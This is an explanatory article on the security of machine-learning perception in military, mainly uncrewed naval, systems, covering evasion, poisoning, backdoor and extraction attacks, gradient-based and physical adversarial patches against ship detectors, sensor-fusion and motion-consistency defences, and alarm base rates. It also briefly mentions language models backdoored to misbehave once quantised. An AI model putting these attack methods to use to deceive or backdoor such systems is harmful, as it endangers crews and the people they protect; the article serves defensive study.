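# Security of naval and military systems that use machine learning in untrusted computing environments

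## Learned models in military systems and the untrusted computing environment

A learned model is a program, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from numbers (its weights) that a training procedure has fitted to data. To build a model that tells tankers from frigates, engineers give the training procedure many labelled pictures of both instead of writing a rule by hand, and the procedure adjusts the weights until the model classifies ships correctly often enough. Running the finished model on a new input is called inference. Navies and armies use learned models mainly for perception, such as finding and classifying ships in camera and radar images, sorting sonar echoes into mines and rocks, and identifying a radio transmitter from its signal. The older name for using software to detect and classify military objects in sensor data is automatic target recognition.

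A learned model can fail even when all of its code works as intended, if an adversary has manipulated its input or training data to produce a wrong answer, whereas hand-written software usually fails because of a programming mistake or a break-in. Military users of learned models therefore have to keep intruders out of their computers, as with any software, and also secure a component whose behaviour nobody can fully determine by examining its contents.

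### Uncrewed vessels in late 2026

An uncrewed surface vessel is a boat or ship that sails without people aboard, either by remote control or autonomously. The sea drones that Ukraine has used against Russia's Black Sea Fleet are mostly remote-controlled and cost close to $250,000 each, according to an August 2025 Reuters report carried by TRT World. The US Navy wants boats that move in swarms without human command, which is harder. A boat without a pilot usually relies on learned models to turn camera and radar data into a list of things to avoid.

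In autumn 2026 an uncrewed ship too large to stow aboard another vessel sailed with a deployed US carrier strike group for the first time. The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* cites a person familiar with the ship, who identified it as Seahawk, a 145-ton, 42-metre vessel from the defence contractor Leidos. (That article dates the carrier's departure from San Diego to late September, while The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* gives 8 October.) Leidos delivered Seahawk in 2021 as an unarmed prototype meant for surveillance equipment and a submarine-tracking sonar, and designed its machinery to run for months without maintenance or a crew.

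According to Leidos, as summarized in ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities*, Seahawk has autonomous navigation and perception, avoids collisions, automatically routes around restricted areas, and switches to other communications paths when the main link fails. In testing it also reached its waypoints without GPS. Its sister ship Sea Hunter travelled more than 2,000 nautical miles autonomously from Pearl Harbor to San Diego. These claims all come from the builder, and not all of the functions need machine learning. Keeping out of a restricted area can be done with geometry on a chart. Engineers do train models for tasks such as recognizing that a distant shape is a fishing boat under way.

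Ceder (2026), in *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M*, reported on 29 September that the Navy was buying 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels. According to El Cronista's *The Armed Forces will receive 30 MUSV vessels with autonomous navigation*, Galliano Marine Services, HII and Saronic Technologies will build ten each, and the trials before the order assessed environmental awareness as well as navigation. Trevithick (2026), in *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships To Finally Advance Its 'Medium' Uncrewed Vessel*, pointed out that the Navy has a poor record with larger uncrewed vessels. The programme had aimed for 36 vessels by the end of fiscal 2027, but on 12 November the official in charge of the Navy's robotic systems promised 30 by the end of 2028, according to Defense Daily's *2028 Target for U.S. Navy to Receive 30 MUSVs*.

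Richards's *Prototype Warfare* reports that the US Navy asked for uncrewed vessels that could travel 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots in waves of roughly eight feet, which would take a hundred hours. Demonstrations tend to be less demanding. The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy* describes a trial near Long Beach in which the shipbuilder HD Hyundai and the defence company Anduril showed the Navy a 368-ton autonomous vessel with what Anduril calls AI-enabled sensor fusion. The trial lasted about three and a half hours, and shore stations monitored the vessel in real time. Neither company has said that the trial included attempts to deceive the ship.

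### The layers of one boat

An untrusted computing environment is a setting in which an adversary may observe or alter some of the inputs, data, software, hardware or links that a system relies on. A useful security analysis specifies which of these the adversary can reach, because no security claim can hold if the adversary controls all of them. If the adversary controls none, the problem is ordinary engineering. Security engineers also identify the components that must behave correctly for a particular claim to hold, which they call the trusted computing base.

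A medium vessel on patrol might carry cameras, a radar, a satellite terminal, and a computer below deck running a model that labels nearby ships. Control software steers the vessel according to the labels.

The outermost layer is the scene, which anyone can attack without access to the boat by putting an object in view of the camera. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the standard reference on such attacks. Its examples include printed spectacle frames that misled face recognition and black and white stickers that misled a road-sign classifier. It also describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred images,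 which takes no sophisticated mathematics. A navy should probably expect similarly simple attacks at sea, with tarpaulins and paint appearing well before optimised patterns, and designers have to allow for the possibility that someone has staged the scene.

An enemy within range can dazzle a camera, return false echoes to a radar or sonar, or transmit counterfeit GPS signals, so the system must allow for false readings from sensors that are working properly. Combining several kinds of sensor, so that an attacker has to fool all of them, helps if designers have trained and tested the combined model against deception. Vassilev and colleagues report that redundant information from several kinds of sensor does not by itself make a combined model robust when an attacker disturbs only one of them, and that researchers have built attacks that work on several at once.

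An enemy can jam the boat's radio link, or locate the boat by its transmissions even when they are encrypted. War on the Rocks' *Feedback Loops and Fundamental Flaws in Autonomous Warships*, a 2022 analysis, describes how an attacker could tunnel into the satellite terminal and then move through the ship's network towards navigation and engineering. It also raises the problem that secure links depend on encryption keys that expire, so a person or an automated system has to load new ones. Designers must assume that the link may be unavailable at any moment and that the enemy knows when the boat is transmitting.

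Training data is prepared far from the water and years before the voyage. Labelling contractors can tamper with it, as can the owner of any website from which developers took pictures. An enemy can also influence it if they know that the boat records what it meets and that its owners will retrain on the recordings. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar risk in industry, where operators of plant-monitoring systems often retrain their attack detectors on recent plant data because the machinery's behaviour changes over time. If an attacker imitates the signals of a corrupted sensor while that data is being collected, the detector learns them as normal and later misses the real attack. A navy that retrains its models on recorded data has to assume that a hostile party supplied some of it.

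Anyone with write access between the training computers and the boat could swap or alter the file that holds the model's weights, and anyone who gets hold of the boat may be able to copy the file. A digital signature proves that the file has not changed since it was signed, but not what the weights do, and nobody can audit weights the way a programmer audits source code. To save memory and power on small onboard computers, engineers often quantise a model, for example by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. The rounding errors can make the model easier to attack, and researchers have built language models that appear harmless at full precision but misbehave once quantised. Testers ashore should therefore examine the exact file that will be used at sea.

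The model is surrounded by ordinary software: the operating system, device drivers, machine-learning libraries and autonomy code. Ordinary intruders can reach this software, as can anyone who contributes to its open-source parts. NIST's taxonomy leaves attacks on the platform to conventional cybersecurity. That division is sensible for a standards body, but it is misleading for a boat because an intruder who can edit the list of detected ships doesn't need to fool the model. It is safest to assume that the software contains flaws its owners haven't found.

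A technician, dockyard worker or captor can gain physical access to the processor. Researchers have recovered simple neural networks from a chip's electromagnetic emissions, and have extracted more complex ones using Rowhammer, a technique that disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. Designers must assume that an enemy who captures the boat can examine the processor for as long as they like.

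Suppliers have access to every layer of a system before the navy takes delivery. In the US programme, the hull, the autonomy software, the chips and the model may all come from different firms, each with suppliers of its own. Vassilev and colleagues cite theoretical work on hidden behaviour that no test could detect, and say it would be a serious problem for supply chains if it proved practical. The buyer therefore has to assume that a delivered component may do more than acceptance tests revealed.

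How many of the eight layers must be trusted depends on the security claim. The claim that the boat will not mistake a ferry for a warship depends on all eight, but the claim that a captured boat will not reveal its encryption keys depends on the processor, the software and their suppliers, and hardly at all on the scene. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, similarly looks for weaknesses along the whole pipeline from data to deployed system.

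### Attacks and levels of access

Names for these attacks vary between communities, and NIST wrote its taxonomy partly to standardize them. The March 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues was still the latest on the institute's site in mid-November 2026. It sorts attacks on predictive models by stage (training or deployment), by what the attacker can control, by what the attacker knows, and by the security property they compromise. Integrity attacks make the model give wrong answers of the attacker's choosing, availability attacks make it useless or slow, and privacy attacks reveal information about the model or its data.

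An evasion attack changes an input, or the scene it records, so that a trained model gives a wrong output. In its classic form it is an optimisation problem. Write f for the model, x for the true image, t for the answer the attacker wants and δ for the change to the image. The attacker then looks for

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) = t,

that is, the smallest change that produces the chosen answer. Someone who has the weights can calculate how the model's error responds to each pixel and push all the pixels in the helpful direction, a little at a time. On digital images the result can be invisible to a person. At sea δ has to be something like paint or netting, and it must go on working as range, angle and light change, which makes the attacker's job a good deal harder.

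Poisoning alters training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Crude poisoning lowers overall accuracy, and developers usually notice because their test scores fall. Targeted poisoning causes wrong answers on a few chosen inputs and leaves the test scores unchanged. Attackers don't always need to write false labels. In clean-label attacks, they supply only the examples, which someone else labels honestly.

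A backdoor, also called a trojan, is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present. In the first demonstration, BadNets in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a target class. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class and treated other images normally. An attacker who plants a backdoor this way must influence the training and later show the trigger to the fielded system. This is less of an obstacle for a state with an agent at a supplier and ships at sea than for a criminal.

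Model extraction means recovering a model's weights, or a working copy of the model, from a device or from the model's answers. An attacker who has only the answers can generally build a model that behaves similarly, but not an exact copy. Capturing the computer can give the attacker an exact copy if the model file can be read from its memory. Vassilev and colleagues point out that extraction is often a step towards other attacks, because an attacker who has the weights can design far stronger evasion attacks.

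Model inversion recovers information about the training data from a model. NIST uses the term narrowly, for producing a typical member of a class, such as an image that resembles the training images but matches none of them. Other researchers have reconstructed actual training samples from the weights of two-class neural networks. A related technique, membership inference, tests whether a given record was in the training set. In consumer applications, these techniques raise concerns about medical records, while a navy would worry that its model could reveal which foreign submarines it has recorded, and how well.

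*Odyssey* (Winder, Jubinski and colleagues, 2021), a report from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, describes two more attacks. Tampering alters the machine-learning system while it runs. A sponge attack feeds it inputs of normal size that take abnormally long to process or use abnormal amounts of energy. NIST now classifies sponge attacks as energy-latency attacks, a type of attack on availability. On a vessel that must generate its own power for weeks and avoid traffic in real time, a sponge attack can do as much harm as one that causes errors.

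The danger from any of these depends heavily on the attacker's access. A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and, under NIST's fuller definition, the training data and defences as well. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs. Grey-box cases fall in between, such as an enemy who knows which published network the developers started from but lacks their weights. Withholding knowledge from attackers gives limited protection, because recent black-box methods typically fool a classifier with fewer than a thousand queries. Attackers can also train a substitute model, craft a deceptive input against it, and use that input on the real target. This often works because different models trained for the same task make similar mistakes.

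Those query counts come from settings like online services, where a query takes a fraction of a second. A patrol boat has no such interface, so an enemy who wants to know how it classifies a trawler has to send a trawler and watch whether the boat turns. Each manoeuvre yields one coarse answer, and a thousand of them would take a very long time and attract notice. A fielded boat may therefore be a harder black-box target than the literature suggests. However, a single captured vessel or leaked file would give the enemy white-box access to the model on every boat that carries it. Designers who test only against uninformed attackers are assuming that neither will happen.

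### What sets military use apart

Banks and hospitals run learned models too, and criminals attack them. The military case differs in degree on several counts, and the differences compound.

An enemy will deliberately look for inputs that a model gets wrong. Suppose a model labels 99 ships in 100 correctly. For a port authority, the one error is a nuisance that occurs at random. An enemy who learns which ship the model mislabels, or how to make his own ship resemble it, will send that ship every time. Average accuracy on a test set is therefore a poor guide to wartime performance. Vassilev and colleagues also report that training a model to resist deception usually makes it somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs.

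Enemies sometimes capture military equipment. Companies keep their most valuable models in guarded data centres, but a navy sends copies of its models out on unattended boats, and states have already seized uncrewed craft at sea.

Distance and jamming both cut uncrewed systems off from the human who might have caught a mistake. Shephard Media's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* reports that Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, contrasted the success of uncrewed systems in Ukraine with the difficulty of using them across 5,000 nautical miles of Pacific at a symposium in Venice in October 2026. The phishing detector mentioned above passed its uncertain cases to analysts. A boat that has lost its link, or keeps radio silence to avoid giving away its position, has no analyst to ask, so its designers must decide in advance what it does when the model's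 confidence is low. Stopping, which is safe for a delivery robot, may not be safe for a warship.

Updates come slowly, which prevents some attacks but makes others last longer. The poisoning incidents that NIST records, against Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Google's spam filter and a malware-scanning service, all relied on systems that kept learning from what users sent them. A boat whose model weights stay fixed for a whole deployment cannot be attacked this way during that deployment. But if, in the first week, an enemy discovers a pattern that fools the model, the pattern keeps working until someone trains, tests, approves and delivers a replacement.

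Training data is also scarce. Recordings of a particular foreign mine on a muddy seabed are much harder to find than photographs of cars. This scarcity pushes developers towards models that outsiders have already trained on other material, which contain whatever those outsiders put in. It also makes every recording from contested waters valuable, including recordings of objects the enemy placed there. A dozen hostile examples have far more influence in a training set of five hundred than in one of a million, although filters for suspicious training samples also work better when the hostile share is large.

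### The 2025 collision off California

In July 2025 two drone boats collided off California during a US Navy test meant to show off the Pentagon's best autonomous craft. One boat had stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another struck its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. The boats came from two rival firms, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, according to a Reuters report carried by TRT World, which drew on videos Reuters had obtained. Judging by their appearance, the stationary boat was a Saronic Corsair and the moving one a BlackSea craft, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone on Drone Boat Collision Off California*. A few weeks earlier, on 23 June, another BlackSea boat had accelerated under tow after a person sent a command by mistake. It capsized the support boat towing it and threw the captain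 into the water; he was rescued and declined medical care.

An anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both builders declined to comment. A single anonymous source is weak evidence for a cause, and the Pentagon's later decision to pause a contract with L3Harris, one of the autonomy suppliers, is consistent with the explanation but does not confirm it. None of the people Reuters quoted suggested hostile interference, and the videos give no reason to suspect it.

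The collision was therefore a failure, not an attack. Vassilev and colleagues make the same distinction, excluding from adversarial machine learning any design or implementation flaws that cause trouble without an adversary. It isn't clear that a learned model was involved in the collision at all. Uncrewed ships also fail because of ordinary mechanical and electrical faults. When IBM's research vessel *Mayflower* crossed the Atlantic in 2022, its sensors and learning systems worked flawlessly, but it had problems with its electrical supply. A broken metal coupling on the generator had ended the previous attempt. War on the Rocks uses the case to argue that removing the crew weakens a ship even if nobody hacks it, because small faults grow when no one is there to hear an odd noise or clear a clogged water intake.

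Accidents and attacks are harder to tell apart at sea than in theory. If Reuters' source is right, the problem arose in the connection between one company's boat and another company's software. That connection would also attract an intruder, though an accident there doesn't show that anyone could exploit it. From a support boat, a vessel stopped by a glitch looks the same as one stopped by an enemy. To tell which happened, investigators need records of the sensor data, the model's outputs and the commands the vessel received. If an enemy has had the chance to alter the vessel, they would first have to establish that they can trust those records.

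## Fooling the cameras that identify ships

### How a detector labels a vessel

A camera turns a harbour scene into a grid of numbers, usually three for each pixel. A detector is a learned model that turns those numbers into a list of objects. For each candidate object, it gives the position of a box around it and a score between 0 and 1 for each class the model knows, such as fishing boat, ferry or warship. The software discards candidates whose best score falls below a threshold and labels the rest on the operator's screen with their highest-scoring class.

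An attacker can make a ship disappear from the screen by pushing all of its scores below the threshold. Raising a score over empty water makes a false ship appear, and raising the "fishing boat" score above the "attack boat" score labels a real attack boat as a fishing boat. Radar helps against missing and false ships because its readings then conflict with the camera's about whether anything is there, but it helps much less against wrong labels.

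### Evasion as a search

Training and attacking use the same arithmetic. The loss, written J(θ, x, y), measures how far a model with weights θ is from the correct answer y on an image x. Engineers who train a detector hold the images fixed and adjust θ until the loss is small. An attacker holds θ fixed and adjusts the image until the loss is large, keeping the change δᵢ to each pixel value within some limit ε:

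maximise J(θ, x + δ, y) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

In this attack, the attacker first decides how much change is acceptable, then does as much damage as possible within that limit. The counterpart is to look for the smallest change that gives a chosen answer.

The loss of a neural network is a complicated function of its input, but for small changes it is close to a straight line:

J(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ.

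The numbers gᵢ make up the gradient: each is the rate at which the loss rises as pixel value i rises. No term in the sum depends on any other, so the attacker can maximise each one separately, adding ε wherever gᵢ is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative. The result is the fast gradient sign method:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

The loss then rises by about ε times the sum of all the |gᵢ|, which is why changes too small to see can work. Even a detector that shrinks each frame to 640 by 640 pixels takes in about 1.2 million values, and tiny changes to all of them add up when each is in the direction that raises the loss.

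The straight-line approximation becomes less accurate further from x, so stronger attacks take a small step, recompute the gradient and repeat, reducing any pixel change larger than ε back to ε. This method is called projected gradient descent. In *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025) used ten such steps against a ship detector at the University of Plymouth. To force a particular wrong answer t, the attacker lowers the loss on t, J(θ, x + δ, t), instead of raising the loss on the true answer.

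Computing a gradient requires the model's weights. Walter and colleagues also tried an attack that does not need them, using an evolutionary algorithm. It kept a population of 50 altered images, bred new ones from those that raised the model's confidence most, and ran for 50 to 500 generations. This can take 25,000 evaluations per image, which an attacker could easily run on a laptop that holds the model but could not realistically run against a patrol boat at sea.

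### Putting the pattern on a hull

At sea an attacker cannot reach the pixels without first breaking into the boat, but can reach the hull. An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern, confined to one part of the scene, that an attacker has optimised to mislead a model. The search becomes

maximise, over printable patterns p, the average over T of J(θ, T(x, p), y),

where T(x, p) is the picture the camera receives when a ship carrying pattern p appears in scene x under viewing conditions T. Each T combines a distance, an angle, a level of light and a sea state, and the average runs over the conditions the attacker expects to meet. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so attackers draw a few random conditions at each step and follow the average gradient. Researchers call the technique expectation over transformation.

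Averaging makes the attack harder, and the formula shows why. A change of colour that raises the loss at 500 metres in flat light may lower it at two kilometres in glare, and the two gradients then partly cancel. In general,

max over p of (average over T of J) ≤ average over T of (max over p of J).

The right-hand side describes an attacker who could repaint the ship for every change of weather. A real attacker paints it once and also has to guess the range of conditions correctly. Paint and printers reproduce only some colours, and the pattern has to be smooth because blur wipes out fine detail.

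The pattern also covers very few pixels. In *When appearance and motion disagree*, Reifschneider (2026) attacked the kind of detector that watches a port for uncrewed attack boats. He used square patches on the lower hull, each spanning about 35% of the shorter side of the vessel's bounding box, and attacked only boats whose shorter side measured at least 32 pixels. At that minimum size, the patch is about 11 pixels across, so the attacker controls roughly 120 pixels instead of several hundred thousand. But the attacker can make the patch as garish as they like because the physical attack doesn't require it to be inconspicuous, though a harbour lookout might well notice it.

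Reifschneider trained the patches under seven simulated disturbances: scale, rotation, motion blur, glare, spray, a low camera angle and a rough sea. He averaged the loss over four random draws at each step. He also trained three detectors on 22,804 images: two YOLO models and a transformer, which has a different architecture. The detectors found undisguised attack boats 91–96% of the time. An attacker with the weights hid the boat from the small YOLO model in 6 of 33 images (18%) and from the large one in 8 of 35 (23%). An attacker who knew only the model family succeeded 18–29% of the time. Patches built on YOLO and tested on the transformer succeeded 5–8% of the time. Each figure is based on a few dozen images, so the apparent advantage of the attacker who knew less is noise, but the drop on an unfamiliar architecture looks real.

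Severe glare and spray raised the miss rate by up to 22 percentage points. Heavy blur or an extreme camera angle could hide a boat that had no patch, so Reifschneider excluded images in which these conditions alone hid the boat. A high evasion rate from a study without this precaution would be hard to interpret.

All 420 of his attempts to make an attack boat register as a fishing or recreational boat failed. Other researchers, whom he cites, used a patch to make cars register as buses in over 90% of trials, some of them physical. Boats may be harder to disguise because they are small in the frame and training pictures are scarce (his attack-boat class had 261 images), but he did not isolate the cause. The 420 attempts also reuse the same few dozen images and one patch recipe, so they are much weaker evidence than 420 independent failures would be. Every attack was digital, with no patch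 placed on a real boat. He also used the same simulated weather to build and test the patches, which if anything favours the attacker.

### Checking the camera against other sensors

If patches mostly make cameras miss boats, a simple alarm that sounds whenever radar tracks something the camera doesn't report would help a lot. The Plymouth group built a more elaborate cross-check for the opposite problem, phantom ships.

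*Adversarial AI Testcases for Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2023) reports tests of attacks on working maritime systems in their normal surroundings. Several attacks succeeded, with consequences of varying severity, and their effects differed from what laboratory work had suggested. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2023) set out a procedure for finding such weaknesses and tried it on a real vessel's AI. These two studies are the strongest evidence that the problem exists outside the laboratory, though they show more about whether attacks work than about how often they do.

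The 2025 defence uses recordings from Bauza, an uncrewed research vessel that the group operates off Plymouth. Between 2022 and 2024 the researchers collected camera footage, radar screens and displays of the automatic identification system (AIS), the transponder network on which ships broadcast their name, type and position. One detector reads each source. The software then applies three tests to every contact. It checks whether the other sources report a matching object, whether the positions agree once a geometric transformation has mapped the radar picture onto the camera's view, and whether the details fit together. The last test is for an attacker who broadcasts a false tanker from the position of a buoy: radar duly finds something there, but far too small. Each test passed adds a fixed amount to the contact's confidence score, and each test failed subtracts one:

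C_final = C₀ + δ₁s₁ + δ₂s₂ + δ₃s₃, kept between 0 and 1,

where C₀ is the detector's own score, each s is +1 or −1, and the developer chooses the amounts δ (which have nothing to do with the attacker's δ). The system doesn't delete suspicious contacts. It shows the lowered score to a remote operator.

Walter and colleagues report reductions in error of up to 100%. They measure error as the mean squared gap between the score and the truth, so a phantom with a score of zero counts as no error. The error fell by the full 100%, from 0.254 to zero, against patches that created phantom objects in the camera picture. Adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data, only reduced it to 0.199. The software probably lowered the phantoms' scores because they had no radar echo. The experiment did not test patches that hide real ships.

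With one spoofed AIS or radar contact, the error again fell to zero, from 0.513. With three it fell only from 0.645 to 0.514, about 20%, and with five from 0.622 to 0.444, about 29%. The researchers emphasise the improvement between three and five, but the rise in remaining error from zero with one contact to 0.514 with three is more worrying. A plausible explanation is that several false contacts can appear to confirm one another, which would be a serious weakness in a system that relies on corroboration. Against alterations spread over the whole image, the fused system cut the error from 0.499 to 0.323, but ordinary JPEG compression cut it further, to 0.195. The researchers fairly object that compression can erase distant boats and buoys along with the attack, and that attackers can design patterns to survive it.

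In 300 scenes without an attack, the fused scores were closer to the truth on average (0.121 against 0.171) but more spread out, which suggests that the system became less confident about some real vessels because nothing corroborated them. This would most likely happen to a small wooden boat with no transponder and a weak echo. The fused system took 0.28 seconds per inference, against 0.10 without fusion. The vessel and the recordings were real, and the group also ran demonstrations at sea, but the researchers created the attacks behind all of these figures by adding them to recorded scenes.

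These results are consistent with NIST's warning that adding sensors does not by itself make a combined model robust. The improvement at Plymouth came from explicit rules for handling disagreement between sensors, which don't help when an attacker makes the sensors agree.

### Paint and tyres in the Russia-Ukraine war

Armies have been trying visual deception in war, though as far as anyone knows they have not used a model's gradients to design it. In 2023, satellite pictures of Engels-2, a Russian bomber base some 300 miles from Ukraine, showed Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers with car tyres laid across their wings and fuselages. Later pictures showed tyres on other types of aircraft, and painted silhouettes of bombers also appeared on the tarmac.

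Observers have had to infer why Russia put tyres on its aircraft. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* suggested at the time that the tyres might break up the aircraft's heat signature and so confuse missiles that compare sensor images with stored images of a target. This fits the timing, as Ukraine was then acquiring missiles with imaging infrared seekers. Other observers thought the tyres might give some physical protection against drones. A year later Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, used the tyres as an example in a panel discussion, saying that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* presented her remark as official confirmation of the tyres'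 purpose. Her quoted words describe the effect of tyres on computer vision models, but not what Russian commanders intended or whether any actual missile missed.

Moore's point was about speed. If a procurement office needs six months to get a model retrained to recognise aircraft with tyres on their wings, an enemy crew can put something else on the wings the next day.

The first painted warship to attract notice was the frigate Admiral Essen, in June 2023. Satellite images showed dark paint over its bow and stern, with the usual grey in between. Naval News' *Russian Navy Attempts To Disguise Its Most Powerful Warship In Black Sea* interpreted the paint as an attempt to confuse Ukrainian drone operators and questioned how well it would work. The first four ships painted this way all carried Kalibr cruise missiles, which Covert Shores' *Russian Navy's New Deceptive Camouflage To Protect Kalibr-Armed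 Warships* thought was unlikely to be a coincidence. According to Army Recognition's summary, British intelligence believed that the paint made ships look smaller and therefore less tempting as targets, and that silhouettes of vessels were painted on quaysides to mislead drone operators. In RUSI's *Russia is painting dark stripes on its warships*, the naval analyst Sidharth Kaushal said the paint was consistent with an effort to counter uncrewed boats. These explanations are compatible, but none comes from the Russian navy.

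Ukrainian sea drones filmed the patrol ship Sergei Kotov in infrared as they attacked it in March 2024, and someone on a nearby merchant ship filmed with an ordinary camera, which allowed a rough test of the ship's paint. Covert Shores' *Russian Navy's Deceptive Camouflage In Black Sea Not Effective Against Infrared* compared the two videos. The black bow and stern stand out in the ordinary video but are not noticeable in the infrared footage. The site's analyst concluded that the paint was unlikely to be meant for infrared stealth, and guessed that it was there to complicate satellite analysis, particularly by software, and to confuse pilots using low-light cameras. Paint doesn't show up in radar satellite images either, and it doesn't affect software that classifies ships in those images, according to Naval News' *New Technology Sees Through Russian Attempt to Hide Ships from Ukraine*.

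The comparison supports combining sensors, at least for paint. Nobody has published a measure of how often the paint fooled the systems that were vulnerable to it. Covert Shores later reported two Russian missile corvettes in patterns resembling the dazzle camouflage of the Second World War, so Russia evidently thought the idea was worth continuing.

### Does it move like a fishing boat?

A fishing boat converted to carry a warhead still looks like a fishing boat. Houthi forces in the Red Sea have used fishing boats as camouflage in attacks on merchant ships, and have put dummies aboard drone boats to make them look crewed. The camera system labels the vessel a fishing boat and the radar confirms that a boat is there, so the two sensors don't conflict. Reifschneider's method is meant to detect this case, whether the false label comes from how the boat is built or from an adversarial patch.

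An attacker who fools the camera still has to reach the target, so the vessel's movement can reveal the attack. Reifschneider's class–motion consistency check takes the vessel's class from the camera and its track from radar, then tests whether harmless vessels of that class move that way. PercepGuard, an earlier system for self-driving cars, used the same idea but measured motion with the camera that the attacker was already fooling. Because Reifschneider's check uses radar, an attacker posing as a pleasure craft must also move like one to pass.

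He measured speed and closing rate, which is how fast the distance to a protected site shrinks. A boat moving at speed v, at an angle φ from the straight line to the site, closes at v cos φ. Closing rate helps distinguish a motorboat passing a harbour mouth at 20 knots, which is ordinary, from one closing on a moored tanker at 20 knots, which is not. For each class with enough data, he chose cutoffs that about 5% of harmless encounters in a validation set would exceed. For recreational craft, the cutoffs were 21.9 knots for speed and 10.9 knots for closing rate.

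Nobody has released radar tracks of real drone-boat attacks, so he constructed simulated ones from a week of US AIS data from June 2023, which contained 153,811 voyages. The transponder positions stood in for radar. Each simulated attack begins with the recorded track of a harmless vessel approaching one of several chosen sites. At a set distance, between 0.5 and 12 nautical miles, a synthetic run towards the site replaces the recording. Any alarm before that point counts as false because the recorded vessel was harmless. The table gives detection rates for boats that the camera has labelled recreational and that begin their run within four miles.

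| Simulated run | Speed check | Closing-rate check |
|---|---|---|
| Straight in, 10 knots | 11% | 27% |
| Straight in, 15 knots | 12% | 94% |
| Straight in, 20 knots | 12% | 95% |
| Straight in, 30 knots | 96% | 99% |
| 20 knots, held 60° off the direct line | 11% | 27% |
| 30 knots, held 70° off the direct line | 99% | 27% |

The lower rows show what an attacker who knows about the check would try. A 20-knot boat heading 60° off the direct line closes at only about 10 knots and stays under both cutoffs (Reifschneider attributes most of the remaining detections at such low closing rates to the innocent part of the track). Going faster at a wider angle triggers the speed check, so the attacker is left with a slow spiral. From six miles, a boat that keeps its closing rate below 10.9 knots needs at least 31 minutes to arrive, compared with 11 minutes for a straight run at 30 knots. A boat that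 spirals in and then turns sharply at one mile does set off the alarm, with a median warning of half a minute. The check therefore slows the attacker, which helps only if someone uses the extra time to look more closely at the boat.

The camera label contributes less than the method's name suggests. Most of the detection comes from knowing where the valuable asset is and noticing which boats head straight for it. When Reifschneider gave every class the same cutoffs, the closing-rate check still caught 91% of boats labelled recreational at 15 knots and 90% at 20. Detection of boats disguised as sailing craft fell from nine out of nine runs to none, but those runs came from only five recorded trips. Statistical models he fitted to many features of motion at once did worse than the two simple cutoffs.

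When Reifschneider tested the checks on harmless traffic he had not used for calibration, at least one check raised a false alarm in 4.9% of encounters. The rate was 12.3% (31 of 253) for recreational craft, the most plausible disguise for a fast boat. These rates come from transponder data, which lacks radar's noise and lost tracks and leaves out small boats without transponders. They also assume that software always matches the right radar track to the right camera detection, which is hard in a crowded harbour. The synthetic boats changed speed instantly and never weaved. Reifschneider treats his numbers as a way to compare checks and choose what to test next at sea, and they shouldn't be relied on for more than that.

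### What an alarm is worth

A 94% detection rate with 5% false alarms sounds like a check that is nearly always right. How often its alarms are right depends on how many disguised boats there are. Take round numbers for illustration: one contact in 1,000 is disguised, and the check flags 90% of disguised boats and 5% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 contacts, 100 are disguised and the check flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. So

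P(disguised | alarm) = 90 / (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%.

If one boat in 1,000 is disguised, about 55 of every 56 alarms will be for harmless pleasure boats. Most ports would have a lower share of disguised boats than that, and at one in 100,000, only about one alarm in 5,600 would be right.

Catching more of the disguised boats would barely make the alarms more reliable. Even if the check caught every one, only 2.0% of its alarms would be right. Halving the false alarms instead would raise that share to 3.5%. The rate of real threats matters even more. If intelligence suggests that one in 20 contacts in a particular channel tonight may be hostile, almost half of the alarms from the same equipment would be right. An operator needs to know which situation applies, and the alarm doesn't include that information.

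An operator cannot fire on a contact that has a 1.8% chance of being hostile. But an alarm makes a contact about 18 times more likely to be hostile, and only about one in 9,500 of the 94,915 contacts that raised no alarm is hostile. Alarms can therefore help the operator decide where to point the one good zoom camera, whom to call on the radio, or where to send the patrol boat. The response to an alarm has to be easy to repeat, because there will be about 50 false alarms for each real one, and polite, because most of the people it reaches will have done nothing wrong.

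A second check could quickly narrow down which contacts are hostile. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, a contact that failed both would be hostile about 24% of the time. But it is difficult to find two checks whose mistakes are unrelated. Of the 21 false alarms that Reifschneider's speed check raised, 16 were also false alarms on the closing-rate check, because a pleasure boat moving fast looks suspicious on both. The second check has to use a different kind of evidence, such as whether anybody answers the radio or whether the figures on deck move.

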